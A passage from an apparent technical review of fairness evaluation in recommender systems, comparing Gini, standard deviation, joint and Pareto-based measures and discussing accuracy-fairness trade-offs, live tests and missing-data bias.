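If a better algorithm raises the share of users who get a hit from 10% to 30%, more users benefit, but their scores also become more spread out. Above 50%, raising the share improves both measures. Real scores are rarely just 0 or 1, but the mean still limits their spread. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of $\bar x$, their standard deviation cannot exceed $\sqrt{\bar x(1-\bar x)}$. On QK-video, this limit is 0.095 for item-based nearest neighbours and 0.191 for the most accurate of the three algorithms. Their actual standard deviations were 57% and 62% of these limits, so most of the difference between them comes from the difference in their means.

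Rampisela and colleagues think the standard deviation behaves correctly here. They criticize the Gini index because it kept rising in their artificial test after half the users had lost their good lists. But the standard deviation is 0.30 both when a tenth of users have a hit and when nine tenths do, so by that measure the two cases are equally unfair. Anyone who thinks of hits as a good to be shared would call the first case much less fair, since a tenth of the users have all the hits, and the Gini index is also much higher in that case.

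The two measures reflect different ideas of unfairness, one about how far apart people's scores are and the other about how unequally people share what the system provides. A test that assumes one of these ideas can't show which is better.

### Scores that no list can reach

Evaluators also apply the Gini index to items, using exposure instead of accuracy. In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) examined eight measures of how evenly a system exposes individual items, which were all they could find in publications up to August 2022. They found at least one flaw in each.

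The most widespread flaw is that no set of lists can reach a measure's best or worst score. Suppose two users get two films each from a catalogue of three. The lists have four places, so at least one film has to appear twice. The most even split is 2, 1 and 1, with a Gini index of 0.17. The least even is 2, 2 and 0, because no list contains the same film twice, and its index is 0.33. In theory the index runs from 0 to 1, but here it can take only those two values.

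The Gini index can be badly misleading when the catalogue has more items than the recommendation lists have places. A hundred users with ten places each can see at most 1,000 different items. If the catalogue has 5,000, the fairest possible lists show 1,000 items once each and have a Gini index of 0.80. The least fair lists show everyone the same ten items and have an index of 0.998. A recommender that scores 0.85 therefore looks very unfair, although its score is much closer to the fairest possible result than to the least fair.

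The researchers fixed this by rescaling each score so that 0 is the fairest result the data and list length allow and 1 is the least fair. The recommender's 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(0.998 − 0.80) = 0.25. The same method works for four other measures. Rescaling changes how good a score looks and how it compares with scores from other datasets, but earlier rankings of recommenders tested on the same data with lists of the same length still hold.

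The repair fails when the lists are as long as the catalogue, because every result is then equally fair and the formula divides by zero. It is also incomplete for measures that give more weight to higher positions in the list, because the researchers could not find a general formula for the best and worst scores.

The other flaws affect one measure each:

| Measure | Example | What goes wrong | Repaired? |
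|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, which is highest when all items have equal shares of the places | Two users both get films 1 and 2 from a catalogue of three | Film 3 has a share of 0, and the formula needs the logarithm of 0 | Yes |
| Coverage, the share of items that appear at all | Lists of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3) change to (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 3) | The score stays the same, though film 1 now appears three times and film 3 once | No, but other measures count how often items appear |
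| Fraction of satisfied items, the share of items that get at least an equal portion of the places, rounded down | There are 1,000 places for 5,000 items | An equal portion rounds down to 0, so any set of lists gets a perfect score | No |
| Violation of coverage disparity, which compares the exposure of similar items | Two users get lists of (1, 2) and (1, 3) | The lists can be unfair if items 1 and 2 count as similar, but are perfectly fair if only items 2 and 3 do | No |

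Entropy is undefined when an item is never shown, which is very common because few recommenders show every item in the catalogue. The standard convention of counting 0 × log 0 as 0 removes this problem. The fraction of satisfied items is more dangerous because its failures aren't visible. A service with fewer recommendation slots than items could show everyone the same ten products and still get a perfect fairness score.

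### Merging fairness with relevance

Equal exposure makes little sense as a goal if nobody likes some of the items. Several measures therefore combine exposure with relevance, on the principle that an item's exposure should match how much users want it. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, tested nine of these joint measures on four datasets, using four recommenders, each with and without re-ranking for fairness. All the accuracy measures usually agreed on which version was best, as did most of the measures of exposure alone, but the joint measures did not usually agree with one another.

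Closely related joint measures can give opposite scores to the same recommendations. Individual-user-to-individual-item fairness and all-users-to-individual-item fairness both compare each item's exposure with a target based on who likes it, but the first does this separately for every user, while the second averages exposure over all users before comparing. Suppose Anna likes only film 1, Ben likes only film 2, and each gets one recommendation. If the system shows Anna film 2 and Ben film 1, both get the wrong film, so the first measure gives the worst possible score of 1. The second gives a perfect 0 because each film has still appeared once, as it should.

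In the tests, three of the joint measures, including the first of these two, ranked recommenders much as accuracy did, with a tau of 0.57 to 1. Four others, including the second, tended to rank them in the opposite order or showed no relation to accuracy. The remaining two, Item Better-Off and Item Worse-Off, had tau values from −0.64 to 0.77, depending on the dataset and the accuracy measure. A researcher who wanted to show that a new algorithm was both fair and relevant could probably find a joint measure that supported the claim.

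Item Better-Off could also divide by zero. It counts the items that have at least 10% more impact on users who like them than they would have under random ranking. The original formula divided an item's actual impact by its impact under random ranking. If nobody in the test data likes an item, both are zero and the result is undefined. Rampisela and colleagues fixed this by comparing the actual impact with 1.1 times the random impact, which needs no division. They also had to leave out items that nobody likes, because each would otherwise count as both better off and worse off.

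Five of the joint measures have such narrow ranges that very different recommenders get similar scores. One of them, Inequity of Amortized Attention, averages the gap between each item's exposure and its relevance over the whole catalogue. In theory it runs from 0, the fairest, to 1. Suppose a user likes five items out of 10,000 and none of them is in her list of ten. The five missing items add 5 to the total gap. The ten unwanted ones also add 5, because exposure falls steadily from 1 in first place to 0 in tenth. The average gap is 10/10,000 = 0.001, so a list with nothing she likes scores as almost perfectly fair. The best possible list, with her five liked items at the top, scores 0.0002.

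On Last.fm, this measure was 0.004 for all eight versions of the recommenders, although their accuracy (NDCG) ranged from 0.102 to 0.261. The researchers also built artificial lists that went step by step from the least relevant and least fair to the most relevant and fairest. Accuracy and exposure measures covered the whole range from 0 to 1, but five of the joint measures stayed between 0 and 0.0015. Multiplying these scores by 1,000 would make them easier to read but would not make the measures agree with one another.

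Combining relevance and fairness in one score can also hide changes in both. Rampisela and colleagues scored places 1 to 5 of each list, then places 2 to 6, and so on to places 5 to 9. Lower places contain fewer liked items but spread exposure over more of the catalogue. As the scored places moved down the list, relevance fell and fairness rose, and these changes were up to a hundred times as large as those in the joint scores. An unchanged joint score may therefore mean that neither quality has changed, or that a loss of relevance has cancelled out a gain in fairness.

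### Distance to Pareto Frontier

The alternative is to keep the two scores separate and measure how close a recommender comes to the best combination that the data allow. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) propose such a measure, Distance to Pareto Frontier, in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*. The frontier is the set of achievable results in which neither relevance nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse.

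The first step is to build the frontier from the hidden test data, which show what each user likes. A program starts with the most relevant lists possible. If a user likes more items than the list has places, it picks those that have had the least exposure so far. If the user likes fewer, it fills the remaining places with the least exposed items in the catalogue. The program then replaces the item that appears most often across the lists with the item that appears least often, one user's list at a time, beginning with users who have the overexposed item at the bottom of their lists, where removing it does the least harm. It records both scores after each replacement and stops when exposure is as even as it can be.

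Suppose Anna and Ben each get one film from a catalogue of two, and both like only film 1. The program first gives them both film 1, for a relevance of 1 and a fairness of 0. It then gives one of them film 2 instead, which lowers relevance to 0.5 and raises fairness to 1. These two points form the frontier. The frontiers for the six datasets in the study had between 499 and 16,202 points.

The second step is to choose a weight between 0 and 1. The program starts at the end of the frontier with the highest relevance and moves along it until it has covered that share of the total length. The point where it stops is the reference point, so a weight of 0.5 selects the midpoint. The last step is to measure the straight-line distance from the reference point to each recommender's two scores, where a smaller distance is better.

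The paper illustrates this with three imaginary models and a frontier whose midpoint has a relevance and fairness of 0.766 each:

| | Relevance | Fairness | Average | Distance to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.376 |

For model C, the distance is $\sqrt{(0.766-0.5)^2 + (0.766-0.5)^2} = 0.376$. Model A ranks first by average because its high fairness makes up for its low relevance, but model C ranks first by distance because squaring the gaps gives more weight to one large shortfall than to two moderate ones.

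The example also shows a flaw that the paper does not discuss. Model A's fairness of 0.90 is higher than the midpoint's 0.766, and the formula counts the surplus as distance. If A's fairness fell to 0.766 and its relevance stayed at 0.20, its distance would improve from 0.582 to 0.566. A measure based on the Pareto frontier should never improve when a model gets worse on one score and no better on the other. Counting only shortfalls would fix this, and would also rank A ahead of B.

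### How robust is the distance?

*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026), a longer follow-up, tests whether the program finds the true frontier. Checking every possible set of lists is infeasible for a real dataset, since even with only 100 items there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten for a single user. The researchers instead took 100 tiny samples from each of the six datasets, each with two to five users, four or five items and lists of three, and checked every combination. The program's frontier matched the true one exactly in 93% to 100% of the samples, depending on the dataset, and was usually close in the rest. This is reassuring, but a program that makes one replacement at a time could stray further from the true frontier with thousands of users. The check also used only one pair of measures,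 NDCG and entropy.

They then compared the distance with a plain average of the two scores, using 16 versions of real recommenders and 12 pairs of measures on each dataset. The two methods chose a different best recommender in 29% of the comparisons, from none on Amazon beauty products to 58% on Last.fm. In a second test with artificial lists, which ran from entirely relevant to entirely irrelevant, the methods differed in 74% of the comparisons. The choice of method clearly matters, but these differences don't show which method is better.

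The main argument against averaging relevance and fairness scores is that the score with the larger spread dominates. Suppose three recommenders have relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average ranks them purely by fairness, but so does the distance from a reference point of (1, 1). This ranking may be reasonable, since someone choosing between three almost equally relevant systems might as well take the fairest.

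Rampisela and colleagues tested which method was more balanced by comparing both with two counts, the number of relevant items recommended and the number of different items recommended. They reasoned that a balanced measure should not correlate too strongly with either count. The average had the stronger correlations more often on four of the six datasets, and the distance did on the other two. This gives the distance a modest advantage, but a measure that captures neither quality well could also correlate weakly with both counts.

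The result also depends on how the evaluator measures distance. Adding the two gaps, instead of taking the straight line between the points, gave the same rankings as averaging the two scores. The researchers explain that no model can beat the reference point on either score, so a smaller total gap always means a higher average, but Model A in their own example beats it on fairness. The identical rankings on real data suggest that such cases rarely affected rankings at the midpoint. They could matter more with a weight near 0, where the reference point has the lowest fairness on the frontier.

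On several datasets, the choice of weight made almost no difference, either because the frontier was very short or because the recommenders were about equally accurate. On the others, the researchers suggest choosing the weight at which the distance agrees equally well with the relevance and fairness rankings, often about 0.3 to 0.4. But that weight would depend on which recommenders are tested. Their other suggestion, which is easier to defend to an outsider, is to set a minimum for relevance, such as an NDCG of 0.8, and use the fairest point on the frontier that meets it as the reference.

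Building the full frontier took about 14 hours on the largest set of test users, but a six-point approximation ranked the recommenders almost identically on every dataset.

The method covers fairness between individual items, and the researchers leave fairness between users to future work. The method may not extend easily to users, because a program that knows what everyone likes can give each user a perfect NDCG of 1, which also makes the scores perfectly even. The frontier then shrinks to a single point, and a system's distance from it only measures how far the system is from perfection. A useful frontier for users would have to reflect what a recommender can learn from the training data, which is much harder to calculate.

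### One framework for dozens of measures

Measures can disagree without any of them being wrong, if they answer different questions. Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, in *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, argue that researchers often choose an unsuitable measure because nothing shows them how the dozens available relate to each other. They classify measures by five questions:

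- Is the benefit exposure or effectiveness?
- Does it go to users or to items and their suppliers?
- Does the measure compare two groups, many groups or individuals?
- Does the system present items as ratings, as an unordered set or as a ranking?
- Should shares be equal, proportional to group size, proportional to usefulness, or independent of protected attributes?

They then argue that two quantities from information theory can express most of the existing measures. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Steck uses to compare a list with a viewer's history. The other is mutual information, which measures how much one fact reveals about another. Suppose a job site has equal numbers of women and men and shows equal numbers of executive and clerical jobs. If men see only executive jobs and women only clerical ones, a person's gender completely determines the type of job they see, and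 the mutual information is 1 bit. It is 0.19 bits if executive jobs make up 75% of what men see and 25% of what women see, and 0 if both groups see the same mix. An evaluator can therefore use mutual information to test whether recommendations are independent of gender without setting an ideal share for each group.

This resolves some of the apparent contradictions. Coverage and the standard deviation of NDCG can rank recommenders differently because coverage concerns exposure for items, while the standard deviation of NDCG concerns effectiveness for users. An evaluator who answers the five questions before the test also has less freedom to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

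However, the framework does not resolve the conflict between the standard deviation and the Gini index. When both are applied to users' NDCG, all five questions have the same answers for each. They differ because the standard deviation measures absolute gaps and the Gini index measures relative shares, and distinguishing these would need a sixth question. A divergence between distributions compares only shares, so it agrees with the Gini index. In the example with hits, the divergence between users' actual shares and equal shares is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of users with a hit. It falls from 3.3 bits to 1.7 as $p$ rises from 10% to 30%. Like Deldjoo and colleagues' earlier measure, the divergence does not depend on the total amount being shared.

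### What would validate a measure

Stress tests with artificial lists can reveal a formula that fails on some inputs or whose scores barely change when the lists do, but showing that the formula captures fairness requires evidence from outside it.

Researchers could compare the measures with people's judgement. They could describe two services, one that finds something good for 10% of its users and one that does so for 30%, and ask which is fairer. The study should concentrate on cases like this one, where the measures differ, because in most cases any sensible measure would rank the services the same way. The answers may also depend on what is at stake. People might accept a gap in film recommendations that they would reject in job recommendations, or they might judge by the lowest scores alone.

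A measure should also detect lasting differences between users, not just the luck of which items were hidden. To test this, an evaluator can randomly split each user's hidden liked items into two halves and score the same recommendation list against each half. If the random errors in the two halves are roughly independent, the covariance of the two scores estimates the variance of users' underlying scores. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.33 in each half and a correlation of 0.4 between halves, the lasting differences have a standard deviation of about $0.33 \times \sqrt{0.4} = 0.21$, and the rest of the spread is noise. Users with only one hidden liked item must be left out, and they may well be among the worst served.

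The hardest test is whether the measures predict what happens to users, such as whether people with a low NDCG are more likely to complain, search by hand or cancel. An operator could go further and randomly assign customers to two versions of its recommender with the same mean NDCG but different Gini indexes. If the more even version neither keeps more of the customers with the lowest scores nor leaves them more satisfied, the index probably does not measure what matters to them.

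## Whether evenness must cost accuracy

After choosing a fairness measure, an operator still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better score on it. Many researchers assume that making lists fairer always reduces accuracy, because an extra constraint leaves the system fewer lists to choose from. Others point to live tests in which fairer lists did no detectable harm. A third group suspects that offline tests exaggerate the loss, because recorded data favour popular items and heavy users. The trade-off also depends on the measure, since more accurate recommenders tend to look fairer by the Gini index and less fair by the standard deviation.

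### What a constraint does to the best score

Suppose a system shows Anna and Ben one film each from a catalogue of two. Anna has a 0.9 chance of liking film 1 and a 0.6 chance of liking film 2. Ben's chances are 0.7 and 0.6. There are four possible sets of recommendations:

| Anna sees | Ben sees | Anna's chance | Ben's chance | Mean | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | Film 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
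| Film 1 | Film 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Film 2 | Film 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Film 2 | Film 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |

With no constraint, the operator shows both users film 1, for a mean of 0.80. If each film has to appear once, only the two middle rows are allowed, and the best mean is 0.75. If the gap between users may not exceed 0.1, only the last two rows are allowed, and the best mean is 0.65. In general,

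$$\max_{x \in C} A(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} A(x)$$

where $S$ contains every possible set of lists, $C$ contains those that satisfy the constraint, and $A$ is accuracy. A constraint can remove options but never adds any, so the best of what remains can't beat the best overall. This holds for any definition of fairness.

The table also shows that fairness to items and fairness to users can conflict. Giving both films equal exposure widens the gap between Anna and Ben from 0.2 to 0.3.

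### What the argument leaves out

The inequality compares the best possible system with the best possible fair system, but an operator's current system may be neither. If it shows Anna film 2 and Ben film 1, its mean is 0.65. A program that searches for the best lists with equal exposure would swap the two films and raise the mean to 0.75.

Many versions of real recommenders leave room for such gains. In *Unveiling the Potential of Recommender Systems through Multi-Objective Metrics*, Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues (2024) returned to the five algorithms they had trained with 32 settings each. For each algorithm on each of three datasets, they counted the settings on its frontier between accuracy and popularity bias. The count ranged from one to 23, so in every case at least nine of the 32 settings could be improved on one score without loss on the other. For LightGCN on Amazon music data,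 a single setting was best on both scores, so switching to it from any of the other 31 would have worsened neither. Operators who already tune for accuracy have less to gain, because the most accurate setting is on the frontier.

The argument also assumes that the system optimises the same quantity that the evaluator measures, but a real system works from estimates. Suppose it estimates Ben's chance of liking film 1 at 0.7 when the real chance is 0.5. Showing both users film 1 then gives a real mean of 0.70, and the equal-exposure rule, which gives Ben film 2, raises it to 0.75. The usual penalty on large values in matrix factorization often improves predictions on hidden data in a similar way. A fairness penalty could have the same effect, but it isn't guaranteed to.

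### Varied tastes make fairness to items cheap

Even where evenness must reduce accuracy, the loss may be tiny. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) worked out when it is large or small. In their model, each user gets one recommendation. A user's score is the benefit she gets from that recommendation, as a share of what her favourite item would give her. An item's score is the total benefit it gets from being recommended, as a share of what it would get if the system recommended it to every user.

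The system first finds the highest score it could guarantee to the worst-off item. It then guarantees every item at least a fraction $\gamma$ of that score and, within this limit, maximizes the worst-off user's score. The "price of fairness" is the share of her score that the worst-off user loses when $\gamma$ is 1, the strictest setting.

Suppose a service has two films, and every user values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The price depends on how tastes are divided:

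| Users who prefer film 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of fairness | 0 | 16% | 29% | 44% |

When tastes are evenly divided, giving everyone their favourite is also the fairest result for the films. When everyone prefers film 1, recommending film 2 more often means giving it to people who don't want it, and under the strictest fairness rule everyone gets film 2 half the time. Greenwood and colleagues prove that if users form two groups with exactly opposite preferences, the loss to users shrinks as the population becomes more mixed, for any number of items.

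They tested the idea with a prototype recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. The system compares the words in each new computer science paper with those in a reader's own earlier papers. Without a fairness rule, more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

The researchers then sampled 200 papers and 500 readers at a time and gradually tightened the rule. The worst-off reader lost fairly little on average up to a $\gamma$ of 0.9, but the loss rose steeply as $\gamma$ approached 1. It was also larger when all the readers came from a single cluster with similar interests. Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise operators to apply a rule of this kind to all users together rather than separately within each submarket.

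These losses are measured in the system's own similarity scores, which only weakly predicted whether a reader would later cite a paper (R² = 0.09). A small loss of similarity may therefore mean a larger or smaller loss of papers that readers want.

### New users can pay the most

A rule that protects items can especially disadvantage users the system knows little about. Suppose 40% of users value three films at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, another 40% value them at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the remaining 20% are new. The new users have the same mix of tastes, but the system can only assign them the average values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5.

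Without a fairness rule, the system shows a new user film 1 or film 3. If it picks between them at random, she can expect 56% of the benefit her favourite would give her. The strictest rule requires the system to show film 2 to some users as well. Films 1 and 3 gain more from being shown to a known fan than to a new user, whose estimated interest is only moderate, while film 2 gains the same from anyone. The system therefore always shows new users film 2, which gives them 22% of the possible benefit, while known users get 73%. If the system had known everyone's tastes, all users would have got 63%.

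Greenwood and colleagues prove that requiring fairness to items can greatly increase the harm from not knowing a new user's tastes. In their model, the worst-off user need lose no more than half her benefit to this ignorance without the rule, but she can lose nearly all of it with the rule. In the arXiv test, however, they treated a random tenth of readers as unknown and found that fairness to papers did not increase the loss from ignorance on average. These readers' recommendations were already so poor that the rule barely changed them.

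### How much accuracy for how much fairness

In *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare a fairness rule to a sales tax. A shop passes part of the tax on to customers through higher prices. How much it can pass on depends on elasticity, which is how strongly purchases respond to price. People keep buying bread when its price rises, but they may stop buying diamonds. Xu and colleagues argue that a recommender that favours poorly exposed suppliers similarly passes part of the burden on to users, who get less accurate lists.

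Their elasticity describes the relation between two groups of items, namely how much one group's total benefit changes when the other's does. It does not directly give the accuracy lost per unit of fairness. Each fairness measure in the family they study implies a different weight for the poorer group. If a rich publisher has a total of 3 and a poor one has 1, the weight on the poor publisher's next game is

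$$\left(\frac{3}{1}\right)^{|t|}$$

times the weight on the rich publisher's. It is 3 when $t$ is 1 and 9 when $t$ is 2. An evaluator who reports only one measure has therefore chosen one of these weights, perhaps without noticing. Xu and colleagues instead average fairness over many values of $t$, which gives a score they call EF.

They compared re-ranking programs, including their own ElasticRank, on data from the games site Steam. These are some of the results for lists of ten, where an EF closer to zero is fairer:

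| | Loss of NDCG | EF |
|---|---|---|
| TaxRank | 6.3% | −1.07 |
| FairRec | 3.3% | −1.97 |
| P-MMF | 1.1% | −0.92 |
| CPFair | 0.9% | −1.57 |
| ElasticRank | 0.5% | −0.83 |

FairRec lost more than six times as much accuracy as ElasticRank and was less fair to publishers, partly because its designers meant it to protect individual items. The loss of accuracy in such a test therefore depends on the method, and a better method may be fairer while losing less accuracy.

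However, none of these programs could have shown a gain. The researchers computed NDCG from the original model's predictions and treated the original list as the ideal, so that list scores 1 by definition. Any change can only lower the score, even if users would like the new list better.

An operator can still calculate a cost per unit of fairness by making the rule stricter in steps. Steck's tests of calibrated film lists, in which each list follows the mix of genres in a viewer's history, provide the numbers for one. The last column is the percentage of recall lost for each 1% reduction in miscalibration:

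| Step in the weight $\lambda$ | Change in recall | Change in miscalibration | Recall lost per 1% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0% | −31% | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | −5% | −41% | 0.12% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | −15% | −53% | 0.27% |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | −47% | −58% | 0.81% |

The first improvements in calibration did not reduce accuracy, but the last ones reduced it greatly, much as in the arXiv test. Whether calibration reduces accuracy therefore depends on how far it is taken, even for one method on one dataset. Few researchers publish curves of accuracy against calibration. Nehzati (2026) notes in a master's thesis, *A Reproducibility Study on Recommender Systems and Fairness Aware Models*, that the field lacks a systematic map of these curves across methods and datasets.

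### When a wider choice of items divides the users

The mean can also hide which users lose accuracy. In *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018) tested programs that make a recommender show more of its catalogue. They used about 1,000 MovieLens users, 1,700 films and lists of five films. One program replaces films recommended to many users with films recommended to nobody, provided the new film's predicted rating is high enough.

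With a nearest-neighbour recommender, the share of the catalogue that appeared at least once rose from 1.6% to 60.5%. The Gini index across users rose from 0.002 to 0.201 for how many of their original five films they kept, but only from 0.0001 to 0.036 for how much of their original total predicted score they kept.

The higher figure suggests that the replacements were very unevenly spread. Adding about 1,000 new films takes about 1,000 of the 5,000 places. If every user gave up one film, all would keep four of their five and the index would be 0. If 200 users gave up all five and the others gave up none, the index would be 0.2, almost exactly what the researchers measured. The program was designed to find places for new films, with no rule about whose places to take. An operator could probably avoid much of this unevenness by limiting how many films any one user gives up.

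How much this matters also depends on which of the two indexes is used. Some users lost far more of their original films than others, but the replacements had nearly the same predicted ratings. If those predictions were right, nobody lost much. Leonhardt and colleagues did not check the new lists against films that users had actually liked, so their experiment does not support their statement that fairness "will always result in a certain decrease in utility".

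To measure any unavoidable loss of accuracy, researchers would use data in which every participant has rated every item, as in the experiments with jokes and faces. They would train an ordinary recommender and a fair one, tune both with equal effort, and score them on ratings held out from both. If the most accurate fair version still did worse over many runs, neither missing data nor poor tuning could explain the difference.

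### A live test at LinkedIn

Offline tests of fairness to users have given mixed results on accuracy. Re-ranking by Rahmani and colleagues raised mean NDCG, penalties used by Zhang and colleagues lowered it, and Eskandanian and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy and the concentration of influence. In a live test, the operator can see what people do with the recommendation lists.

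LinkedIn ran such a test on its search tool for recruiters, described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). The recruiters are the users, and the job candidates are the items. For each search, the tool works out the shares of women and men among the candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria, then tries to keep the same shares at the top of the list. If 40% of qualified candidates are women, the top ten should include at least four women and the top 25 at least ten.

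The program fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that gender's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender hasn't reached its maximum.

For three weeks in 2018, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw the adjusted lists and the other half saw the ordinary ones:

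| | Ordinary lists | Adjusted lists |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew against the less favoured gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | | within 1% of ordinary lists |
| Messages that candidates accepted | | within 1% of ordinary lists |

Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a gender's share of the list to its share of qualified candidates. A skew of −0.259 therefore means the less favoured gender typically had about 77% of the places that would match its share of qualified candidates. With the method, this rose to 99%. The small differences in messages were not statistically significant, and LinkedIn adopted the method for all its recruiters.

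The result makes sense if many candidates are about equally suitable. Suppose the top ten each have a 20% chance of accepting a message and the next few have 19.6%. Replacing two of the ten lowers the expected number of acceptances from 2 to 1.992, a loss of 0.4%. The constraint argument still holds, but the loss is too small to notice. In LinkedIn's offline simulations, by contrast, the ordinary ranking by score had an NDCG of 1 by definition, so any departure from that order could only lower it.

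A result within 1% does not rule out a smaller loss, and accepted messages are only an early step towards a successful hire. The test measured fairness to candidates but only averaged recruiters' success, so it can't show whether some recruiters got worse lists while others got better ones.

### What listeners notice

Evidence from music services also suggests that recommender systems can treat items more fairly with little loss to users. In *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) found that some recommendation rules at Spotify substantially improved fairness to artists with no noticeable fall in listeners' satisfaction. They also proposed a rule that adapts to how readily each listener accepts the fairer content, which would show more of it to the people who mind it least.

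The researchers used records of past recommendations, rather than a live test, to estimate how listeners would have reacted to each rule. This technique, called counterfactual evaluation, saves a company the expense of trying every rule on its customers, but the estimates are reliable only for recommendations that the old system sometimes made.

Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues tried two ways of reducing popularity bias and asked music listeners about the results. Neither method made listeners less satisfied with their lists. One, which promotes less popular items, gave them fewer familiar songs but a stronger sense of discovery, and this could ultimately raise satisfaction. An offline test would probably have scored most of the unfamiliar songs as misses.

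To show that serving users evenly does no harm in practice, an operator would have to run a live trial of a recommender designed for evenness and decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. Suppose 60% of customers normally return the next month, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 59.4%. By the usual standards for such tests, each half of the trial would need about 107,000 customers. Detecting the same fall among the worst-served tenth of customers would take about a million in each half.

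### Likes that never reached the data

Offline tests count an item as a miss if the user never came across it, and most such items are unpopular. *When Popularity Fails* (Raj, Prateek and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical split in which the less popular 80% of a catalogue receives 20% of interactions. An item in the most popular 20% then has, on average, 16 times as many interactions as an item in the rest.

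This can make a fairer list look worse than it is. Suppose half of the hits that a user would like appear in her hidden test data, but only 5% of the little-known films she would like do, because she has hardly ever come across any. The ordinary system recommends ten hits, and she would like 40% of them. A fairer system recommends five hits and five little-known films. Here is how it does if she would like half of those little-known films, and if she would like only a fifth:

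| | Ten hits | Mixed list, half of the little-known films liked | Mixed list, a fifth liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films she would like | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Of these, expected in the test data | 2 | 1.125 | 1.05 |
| Measured precision at 10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the middle column, the fairer list is actually 12.5% better, but the ordinary test makes it look 44% worse. In the last column, the fairer list is 25% worse, and the test makes it look 48% worse. The test gives the two mixed lists almost the same score, so it cannot distinguish a harmful change from a useful one.

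The same problem distorts comparisons between users. Suppose Anna and Ben would each like four of their ten recommendations. If, on average, half of Anna's likes appear in the test data and a tenth of Ben's do, their measured precisions will average 0.20 and 0.04. Equalising these scores may make Anna's list worse, even though the two lists were equally accurate to begin with. Missing data can therefore exaggerate both a recommender's unfairness and the accuracy lost in correcting it.

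### Tests that correct for missing likes

If the evaluator knows how likely each kind of like is to appear in the data, she can compensate by giving the rarer ones more weight. Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring:

$$\text{estimated number of likes} = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The sum covers the items on the list that appear as likes in the test data, and $p_i$ is the probability that a like of item $i$ would appear there. In the example, each like of a hit in the test data counts as 1/0.5 = 2 likes, and each like of a little-known film counts as 1/0.05 = 20. The expected scores equal the true numbers of likes, which are 2 × 2 = 4 for the ten hits and 1 × 2 + 0.125 × 20 = 4.5 for the better of the two mixed lists. Joachims, London and colleagues explain how methods of this kind, which treat each recommendation as an action with an effect, allow unbiased evaluation from biased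 data.

The correction makes individual scores vary widely, because only about one mixed list in eight would include a little-known film that appears in the test data, and that film would then count as 20 likes. It would take around a thousand users to distinguish 4.5 from 4 with reasonable confidence. The weights also have to be right. If the evaluator thinks that 10% of likes for little-known films appear in the data when only 5% do, the mixed list's score falls to 3.25 and it looks worse than the hits again. If people never had a chance to see an item, $p_i$ is zero and no weight can correct for its absence from the data.

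When recommendations are random, the operator knows how likely each item was to appear and doesn't have to guess. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019) contains 160 million listening sessions, some of them collected while the service chose tracks uniformly at random. But random picks rarely match the lists under test. A random pick from a catalogue of 10,000 items has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being on a given list of ten.

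Data on users' reactions to random recommendations could show directly how much of the apparent loss of accuracy is an artefact of ordinary records. An evaluator would score an ordinary recommender and a fairer one on both kinds of data. If the fairer system were less accurate only on the ordinary records, the loss would be an artefact, whereas an equal loss on both would be real.

Some methods address the imbalance in training instead. Raj and colleagues create artificial user histories that give extra weight to the less popular items a person has chosen. They report that this improved NDCG for those items by up to 69.8% on films and books without reducing overall quality. This best-case result suggests that ordinary training fails to capture some tastes.

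### When biased labels reverse the result

Research shows that a fairness rule can even raise the accuracy of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as "will like it" and "won't". Suppose 70% of a service's users belong to one group and 30% to another. In both groups, 60% would like a certain film, and nothing distinguishes them from those who wouldn't. The data include all of the first group's likes but are missing a third of the second group's, so only 40% of the second group appear to like the film.

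A classifier trained on these records recommends the film to the first group only. A rule known as equal opportunity requires it to reach the same share of the people who like the film in both groups. The most accurate way to obey the rule, even by the records, is to recommend the film to everyone:

| | Correct according to the records | Really correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend to the first group only | 60% | 54% |
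| Recommend to everyone | 54% | 60% |

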